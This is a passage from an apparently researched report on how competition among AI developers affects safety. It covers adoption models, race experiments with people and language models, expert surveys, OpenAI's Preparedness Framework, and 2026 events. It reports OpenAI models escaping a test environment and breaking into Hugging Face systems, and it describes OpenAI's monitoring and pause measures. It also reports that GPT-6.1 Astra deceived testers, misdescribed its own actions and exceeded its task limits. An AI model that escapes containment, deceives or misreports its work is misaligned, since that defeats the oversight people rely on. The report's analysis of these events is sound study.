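Firms left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a disaster does damage equal to four times a sector's output, but the firm bears only twice that output. Full adoption takes about 30 years instead of just over 40 for the slower-growing technology, and about 40 instead of almost 60 for the faster one. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt it.

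Each sector in this model has one representative firm, which adopts the technology too quickly because other people bear some of the harm, so the result does not depend on rivalry. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology could correct this if it were higher in sectors that are less likely to be able to switch back. A single tax rate for all sectors could slow adoption but not change the order in which sectors adopt, so they also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk is low enough.

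### Learning in use and learning in the laboratory

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans changes this assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025). In his model, people can discover a harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If half the economy adopts a harmful AI system in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm by the second is one half.

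Let $b$ be the benefit of full adoption per period, $d$ the damage if AI is harmful, and $w$ the weight of the second period relative to the first. The worked example has $b = 10$, $d = 70$ and $w = 1$, so a harmful system brings a net loss of 60. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below $b/d$, or 14% in this example.

When people learn by using AI and can reverse its adoption, full adoption is worthwhile up to a higher risk:

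$$\mu < \frac{(1+w)\,b}{d+wb}$$

This limit is 25% in the example. Between 14% and 25%, the first period brings an expected loss, but what people learn from it is worth more than the loss.

If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below $b/[(1+w)d - wb]$, about 8% in the example. Between about 8% and 17%, partial adoption is best. At a 10% risk, the best first step is to adopt AI in three-quarters of the economy, which is worth 6.4, compared with 6 for full adoption and 3 for none. Partial adoption gives a good chance of finding the harm and leaves a quarter of the economy free to avoid it. The formulas printed in Gans's 2024 draft give 33% instead of the 25% limit and 20% instead of the 17% limit, but the payoffs in the same draft give the lower figures.

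Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without any adoption. The table shows how each way of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a world where nobody can learn. A planner is optimistic if AI looks worth adopting on current evidence and pessimistic if it does not.

| Way of learning | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
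| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to delay thus holds most clearly when adoption is irreversible and people can discover the harm without adopting the technology. They defend the second assumption by pointing out that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans replies that laboratory tests work best when test conditions resemble real ones, as with medicines and building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to a product. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but still change how people behave once millions use it.

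Both arguments can be right about different faults. A laboratory can check whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, but it cannot easily find out whether pupils who use the model for years will stop learning to write. The case for early release is therefore stronger for slow social effects than for dangerous capabilities, provided schools could still remove the model later.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

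Acemoglu and Lensman assume that some sectors get stuck but do not explain how. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) offers one explanation. When each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events can lock an economy into one that may not be the best. Arthur found that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand was not enough to predict the winner, and that standard taxes or subsidies could not easily change the outcome afterwards.

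Suppose half of all customers value product A at 10 and product B at 8, while the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each existing user adds 0.1 to a product's value, perhaps by contributing data or compatible tools. If A happens to get more than 20 users ahead, even customers who would otherwise choose B start to choose A, and A's lead keeps growing.

Now suppose that when A leads by 100 users, people discover that B is safer, and every customer values the extra safety at 5. Customers who naturally prefer B still get 3 more from A, because A's extra users are worth 10 to them, while B's natural appeal and extra safety are together worth 7. A regulator would need to tax A by more than 3 to get these customers to choose B, and by more than 7 to get everyone to do so. The necessary tax rises as A's lead grows.

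Arthur also found that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A developer may therefore gain from looking like the eventual winner, and so has another reason to launch early. But lock-in is not inevitable. If customers can easily move their data and tools to B, A's existing users add less to its value and its lead matters less.

Rival products can make correction easier, since customers can leave a faulty system only if they have an alternative. Gans warns that markets may not supply enough variety, because commercial pressure and the desire to beat established benchmarks concentrate research on a few designs. In nuclear power, military criteria shaped the early choice of reactors, and the industry kept using those designs although others might have been safer or more efficient. Gans suggests public funding for AI designs that companies neglect, so that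 alternatives exist when a fault appears in the dominant one.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI defends early release as part of "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system, learns from its use and applies the lessons to the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) starts from the premise that AI progress is continuous. It argues that if each system is a modest step beyond the last, lessons from one will help make the next safe.

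Critics doubt that lessons from deploying current models will always carry over to later ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models but expects some future models to defeat the safeguards that worked on earlier ones. Greater ability could both defeat those safeguards and make failures more dangerous at the same time. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that continuous progress can still be very fast. OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years and eventually to change it more than the past five centuries have.

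Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that the approach works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor (*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan, 2025). By this standard, competition could help if it leads companies to release small updates more often, and hurt if it leads them to save up a large advance for a launch that beats a rival's.

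Another premise is that real use reveals faults that tests miss, and there is good evidence for it. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that people often misused the company's models in ways other than those it had most feared. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a new model for long tasks. But OpenAI found these failures during limited internal use, so they are stronger evidence for releasing a model to a small group first than for releasing it to the public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Fortune that gradual rollouts may still expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it.

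In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a small group of users may be enough to reveal a danger. The chance of learning about the danger rises quickly with the first few users and reaches certainty at some number, beyond which adding users provides no more information. In one version of the model, a quarter of that number gives a 50% chance of learning. When the danger is uncertain enough to justify testing, the developer tends to include more people than would be best for society, because it is more optimistic and bears less of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator decide whether a limited trial is necessary and use the results to allow or refuse full release.

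OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adapt to AI, and that people can adapt better once they have used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that first-hand experience has brought more people into the debate about how to adopt AI. But early release can also shorten the time society has to adapt. Mowshowitz describes the launch of ChatGPT as a starting gun that greatly increased interest in AI and spending on it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI acknowledges that deployment could accelerate an unsafe race and says it would significantly change its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits.

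Adaptation can also worsen Collingridge's dilemma, because teachers who redesign their courses around a chatbot will have more work to do if the school later withdraws it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, this raises $\eta$.

The order in which people get access also affects how well they can adapt. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a contest between attackers who exploit software flaws and defenders who repair them. Defenders have more steps to complete because they must test a repair and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides a better AI model at once leaves this disadvantage in place and can make defenders worse off. Landolt and colleagues find that defenders do better if they get the AI model first than if the developer releases it to everyone at once or withholds it. Defenders adapt during the gap between the two releases, so a developer that shortens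 the gap to beat a rival also reduces their protection.

Iterative deployment requires that the developer can stop when it discovers a serious fault. OpenAI's 2026 account says that testing must be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a model. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that developers must use each release partly to work out when to stop. He would allow more aggressive experiments when the developer keeps control of the model, because the developer then has better options if something goes wrong. The MIRI essay rejects iterative deployment for systems that might cause human extinction, since nobody could learn from that failure and try again.

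A way to stop is of little use if the developer demands too much evidence before using it. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of treating concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He cited OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of iterative deployment that allowed for caution. OpenAI's 2025 statement allows for restraint, such as limiting risky models to trusted users or controlled settings, but it does not specify how much evidence of danger would trigger those limits.

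### Adding a rival and partial liability

Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Guerreiro and colleagues all leave out competition between developers. Adding it could change the firm's decision in the worked example. Suppose a single firm receives all the benefits and bears all the harm, and withdrawal fails 60% of the time. Waiting for the perfect test is worth 9 to the firm and deploying now is worth 8.4, so it waits. If waiting would lose it a third of its later sales to a rival, waiting is worth only 6, and the firm deploys now. Because the rival would make those sales instead, they are not a loss to society and do not justify the extra risk.

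A firm that bears only a third of the harm would deploy now even without a rival, because deploying is worth $16 - 2f$ to it, or at least 14, and waiting is worth 9. It also has less reason to make withdrawal work. Reducing the chance of a failed withdrawal by ten percentage points is worth 0.6 to society but only 0.2 to the firm. The firm will therefore reject some improvements whose benefit to society exceeds their cost, such as keeping an older system ready as a backup.

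## Experiments and surveys on behaviour under competitive pressure

Economic models predict what firms would do if they weighed risks and rewards consistently. Experiments can test whether people behave that way when they gain by moving fast and lose by being careful. Surveys record what experts and companies believe about the danger.

### A race between two imaginary companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online game in pairs. Each player ran a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

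Unsafe moves also earned more points. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

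The danger came at the end, when a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was

$$\text{setback risk} = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{Unsafe moves}}{\text{all moves}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, if both players make the same move every time.

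| Player's move | Rival's move | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

With a 10% maximum, two players who race do slightly better than two who are careful. With a 60% maximum, each player does best by copying the other, much like the race driven by fear of missing out in Choi and colleagues' model. With a 90% maximum, a player who always chooses Unsafe and wins will usually lose everything.

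Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict their moves in the race.

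In the 10% group, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that accounted for nationality and the link between paired players, the groups did not differ significantly.

The positive findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. Some of these patterns arise by chance, so the findings need to be confirmed in new data. The clearest finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by $e^{0.607}$, or about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

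That estimate applies to players who had themselves just chosen Safe, and it depends on the statistical method. The preregistered type of regression allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. With that method, the coefficient falls to 0.282, or about 1.3 times the odds, and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the apparent reaction to an opponent may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

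Position in the race also mattered, but its effect depended on what had happened in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients gives the following estimates.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Only the opponent chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

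Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe play mainly among players who had just played safe. Players who had just played Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were ahead. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect of position across all situations, it was close to zero. The paper's title therefore describes the effect of falling behind too broadly.

The rules may partly explain even that result. Because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, someone who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points per round without risk. A real company that lags behind its rivals can still face lawsuits and lose customers if it releases a faulty product.

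The game also made past risks easy to undo. When the maximum setback risk was 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in four of the first five rounds had a risk of 48%, but five Safe moves would then reduce it to 24%. In a real AI system, a flaw remains until someone finds and repairs it, even if the developer is more careful with later products.

The experiment's main limit is that Fernández Domingos and Han kept competition constant. Every player had one rival and the same prize, and nobody developed the technology alone. The experiment therefore shows how people behave in a race, but not whether adding competition makes them take more risks. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work.

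### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) gave the same game to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Fernández Domingos and Han are among its authors, so it is not an independent replication. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

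Each model's play was also less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, but every Claude Opus 5 run followed one of two, and in both of these the two players began by choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano came close to people's average, but about half of its runs fitted none of the patterns.

Some AI models responded to danger much more sharply than people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. This is closer to the choices that the payoffs favour. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a mathematical model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. Pham and colleagues report that, when payoffs strongly affect which strategies spread, this model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels. People's rates of 64%,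 56% and 56% fit the model only if that effect is very weak. Economic models that assume careful calculation may therefore overstate how much a greater danger would slow a race between people.

The language models were also easy to steer. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks, the share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that used such a model to plan its releases might get very different advice depending on how it worded the request.

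It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues report this test only for Qwen. Several of the other models were also small, cheap versions, which may play differently from their makers' strongest models.

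Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of moves with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These races cannot isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

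### Comparing more competition with less

Older experiments on contests, unrelated to AI, compare behaviour under different degrees of competition. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) let players choose how much risk to take in trying to perform better. They varied the number of players, two or eight, and how strongly the result depended on performance. In one version, a better performance only improved a player's chance of winning, as extra tickets do in a lottery, while in the other the best performance always won. Players were especially inclined to take risks in eight-player contests where the best performance always won.

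Adding rivals can even lead people to take risks that do not benefit them. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) describes a tournament by Eriksen and Kvaløy (2017) in which no strategy was better than avoiding risk altogether. Players still took more risk when there were more players, and when they learned how much the previous winner had earned.

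Brookins and colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembles testing a product before release. Participants saw 15 face-down cards, each green or red, and had to predict which colour was in the majority. They could turn over cards before answering, which made each prediction more reliable but used up resources they could have used for other predictions. Some participants earned money according to their own results, while others competed with their peers for it.

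The effect of competition on how much evidence participants gathered depended on what they knew about their peers. With no information about their peers, participants who competed could gather more evidence than those who did not. When they saw both how much evidence their peers gathered and their peers' scores, those who competed gathered less. Seeing only one of the two made little difference to those who competed.

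AI companies can easily see a rival's products and test scores, but they often know much less about how long the rival spent looking for faults, so it is hard to say which version of the experiment their situation resembles. The result of Brookins and colleagues suggests that some companies would test less if they could see both. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, seeing a rival's progress helps firms to hold back, because each can respond if the other speeds up. Publishing test results might therefore support restraint when companies have agreed on a standard, but undermine it when each company wants to do the least testing it can get away with.

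Competition may not explain all risk-taking. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) found that people seemed to enjoy taking risks for their own sake and reasoned short-sightedly about their opponents. Contest rewards may have weakened this taste for risk. If people in an industry share this taste, some of their risk-taking would continue without rivals.

Studies outside the laboratory have also produced conflicting results on whether those ahead or those behind take more risk. According to Brookins and colleagues, earlier research found that mutual fund managers bought riskier assets when their mid-year results were below average. Taylor (2003), however, found that leading managers took more risk than trailing ones. So the mixed effect of position in the AI race game is not unusual.

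Contest experiments give better evidence than the race game that competition itself can change behaviour, because the experimenters varied competition directly. They support the first part of the causal claim most clearly when there are many rivals and the winner takes most of the reward. But participants played for small sums, and no customers punished them for poor quality. In Tsoy's model, competition can make AI products safer because customers punish poor quality. No one in these experiments had to repair or withdraw a product, so they don't show whether competition makes correction harder.

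### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

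Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

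In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The average estimated probability of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics was 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and about 7% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts. For dangerous capabilities, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%, so the experts apparently considered the danger from competitive dynamics easier to reduce. However, the researchers did not specify which efforts they meant, and the experts may have imagined different policies.

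These numbers measure how much harm experts expect from competitive dynamics. They cannot be used to confirm that competition leads to unsafe releases, because the definition of the risk already included that effect. They also come from a small part of the panel, since people rated only risks they claimed to know about and only 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in this one. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics did not reach the top five.

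The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. Some members nominated themselves through a public form, and only 163 of the 826 people whom Saeri and colleagues invited through trackable channels completed the survey. Past research has found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a strong forecasting record do. In addition, the survey's definition of catastrophe counts a financial loss of $100 billion and a million deaths as the same level of harm, so an expert who expects a race to end in a market crash and one who expects mass casualties could give the same answer.

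The experts considered developers of general-purpose AI and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues note that competition could weaken both. A developer that takes precautions may fall behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to lobby for looser rules. Such lobbying would make AI harder to govern as well as less safe, although the ratings do not measure whether it happens.

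The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. The authors include two bank employees and many of the experts who took part. One author, The Anh Han, also worked on both versions of the race game, so the three studies are not entirely independent.

### What large companies tell the public

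Companies rarely mention this danger in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 documents from the world's 100 largest companies by stock-market value and a random 100 of the next 900. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and people then checked the results.

None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics as an AI risk. One company in the random sample did, which gives an estimate of 0.9% for the largest 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0% to 4.9%). Of the largest 100, 41% acknowledged that AI could discriminate against people, and 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The largest 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose models, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic were missing because the study covered only publicly listed companies.

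Companies that don't mention competitive dynamics may still feel competitive pressure. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that when American companies discussed AI risks in their mandatory reports to the financial regulator, those risks were mainly legal and competitive. A company can tell investors that rivals may overtake it without admitting that this might lead it to release an unsafe product. Such an admission could alarm customers and help someone who later sued the company, so managers have good reasons to leave it out.

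The statements are more informative about governability. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked a measure to the risk it was meant to reduce. A regulator reading these documents therefore cannot tell whether a company that doesn't mention competitive pressure is handling it well or ignoring it. Saeri and colleagues emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, and only 16 responded. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded this study on the same terms as the expert survey.

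### Asking the people who do the work

Neither study asked engineers or security managers whether anyone had pressed them to deploy a system early, or whether they could shut it down. Staff would know things that outside experts and public documents cannot reveal, such as whether a manager shortened a test after a rival's launch. But they may not know why a deadline moved. For example, an engineer might blame a competitor for a date the company had already promised to investors.

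Survey answers about shutting down an AI system need careful interpretation. A security manager may sincerely believe that an off switch works without ever having used it, or may know how to stop a model but not how the company's other software would cope. Researchers would learn more by asking when staff last practised a shutdown, how long it took and which services stopped. They could then compare companies that have many close rivals with companies that have few, which would help show whether competition is associated with slower or more expensive correction.

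## What AI companies did before release

Some AI model testers have told journalists that their employer rushed them. Companies have also published rules on how they may respond to a rival's release, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some work for safety reasons while competing closely with each other. Unlike the experiments, this record involves real products and large sums of money. It is weaker evidence about causes, because outsiders cannot observe what a company would have released without rivals.

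### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

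*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (Investing.com, 2025) linked the cuts to OpenAI's effort to keep its competitive edge, and City AM named Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as the rivals. Testers know how much time they had, but they know less than the managers who set the schedule about why it changed. The eight accounts are therefore good evidence that testing became shorter, but only circumstantial evidence that competition was the reason.

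A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs. The framework explains that new methods let OpenAI improve models more often and with less training, so the company needed automated tests that could keep up. A small update to a familiar model may also need less testing than GPT-4 did. But automation explains only how OpenAI could test faster, not why it wanted to release so often or why, according to the newspaper, testing had become less thorough.

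Automation also affects which faults testers find. Under the framework, every model within its scope goes through automated tests that estimate whether it has dangerous abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to make the model misbehave. If the automated scores stay below set levels, the committee may decide that no more testing is necessary. A model could then pass because the automated tests don't measure the ability that makes it dangerous. OpenAI says it checks for this problem with periodic expert studies.

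### Safety reports and release dates

A company in a hurry can also release a model before publishing its test results. OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". In the framework itself, it promises results for "major deployments" but may shorten or black out parts to protect safety or intellectual property. Both promises let OpenAI judge which models count, and its Safety Advisory Group decides when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI could therefore release a model without a report and still keep its promise if it judged that the model was not at the frontier.

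Tsoy's result that competition can improve safety depends on buyers knowing about a product's faults before they adopt it. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra on the day of release, so customers could read it before adopting the model. Publishing on release day still gives the public no chance to object before the release.

### Rules that depend on rivals

The clearest written link between competition and safeguards is a section of OpenAI's framework headed "Marginal risk". It deals with a rival that releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. If OpenAI can confirm that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only on three conditions:

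- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that an attacker whom one company refuses can use the other's model, so strict safeguards at the first company prevent less harm than they used to. OpenAI wrote that the third condition is there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", but the condition allows the least careful company to set the minimum for everyone else. Fortune (2025) reported that the condition drew criticism.

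The first condition is also weaker than it looks if several companies adopt the same rule. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 5%. OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards, which adds 0.2 percentage points, an increase it judges not meaningful. If four other companies do the same, the five together add a full percentage point, as much as the entire risk before the rival's release.

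Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from models that other companies have already deployed. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when this baseline alone changes the group's advice, so outsiders would find such a change harder to detect than a formal use of the clause.

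OpenAI's rule permitting weaker safeguards shows that the company's leaders expected a rival's release to put pressure on their standards and wanted the option to respond, though it does not show that OpenAI has weakened its safeguards. The framework was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic has also made promises that depend on rivals. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, describes the company's first pledge to slow down as one that applied only if every rival did the same. The commentator dismissed it as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a credible conditional promise could help two firms slow down together when neither would do so alone. Such a promise becomes less useful as more companies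 must agree.

### A case study of four companies

Rules have little effect if the people who apply them cannot delay a product. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines this problem at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that exists formally but has little influence on decisions. Unlike "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles mainly for show, ethics suppression can occur even when everyone involved is sincere.

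Frimpong read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and sorted the evidence under five headings: which oversight structures a company had, whether they could influence decisions, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could escalate concerns, and how the influence of oversight changed. All four companies had visible oversight structures, but these were mostly advisory and had little power to change strategic decisions. Frimpong concluded that as competition grew, reviewers had less time and their work risked becoming a formality.

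The choice of cases makes it hard to test whether competition was the cause. Frimpong picked companies that faced strong competition and already had documented disputes over AI, so the study has no company facing weak competition to compare them with. The best-known dispute at Google, over the dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, came before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so it cannot have resulted from the race that followed. At Microsoft, Frimpong found less visible conflict but still counted the company as exposed to the same risk. One researcher did all the coding, without interviews or internal records, and Frimpong acknowledges that another reader might have emphasised different events.

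The study is more useful as a description of how oversight can lose influence without anyone abolishing it. OpenAI's framework partly fits that description because its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. Frimpong suggests minimum testing periods, a protected period for raising concerns, and reviewers who can delay a release. The journal accepted the paper in July 2026, weeks before OpenAI announced that it was holding back some of its own work.

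### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. A model reaches this level, the highest in OpenAI's framework, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that OpenAI also paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified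 adequate safeguards.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. The largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other research were still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

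OpenAI also added checks that use computing power and can slow its work. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. For the most serious alarms, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI adopted these measures voluntarily, which suggests that it cared about more than speed, though it may have done so because it feared another break-in.

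OpenAI's explanations of the pause differ. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach, but that the breach had shown how urgent they were. The breach and the results for Astra came so close together that outsiders cannot tell whether either alone would have led to the pause.

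OpenAI slowed down without a matching commitment from Anthropic, its closest rival, although both companies were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said on 14 August that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. By early September, Anthropic had temporarily changed its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the industry needed slowdowns that others could predict and verify instead of one-off decisions.

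OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level. It confirmed that the model had reached that level and said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI may have built the necessary safeguards quickly, or it may have hurried to finish them. Outsiders would need to know the release date OpenAI had originally planned, and which planned tests it had not completed, to tell which happened.

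### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October and would have run ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the release, and the company confirmed this to Reuters. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also fallen short in staying within the limits of its task.

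The cancellation is stronger evidence than the August pause that a company can resist pressure, because OpenAI gave up a product that was close to launch. OpenAI cited test results, so oversight appears to have changed a commercial decision. Frimpong found that oversight lacked this power at all four companies. However, the public record doesn't show whether safety staff insisted on the cancellation or senior managers had their own reasons for it.

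The decision may also have been good business. A programmer who pays for an AI assistant will soon be annoyed if it changes files without permission and then misdescribes what it did. As in Tsoy's model, companies have a commercial reason to prevent faults that hurt their own customers. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, so customers could still buy a recent model. Cancelling would have cost more if the company had been relying on GPT-6.1 to catch up with a rival.

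### Anthropic's delayed training run

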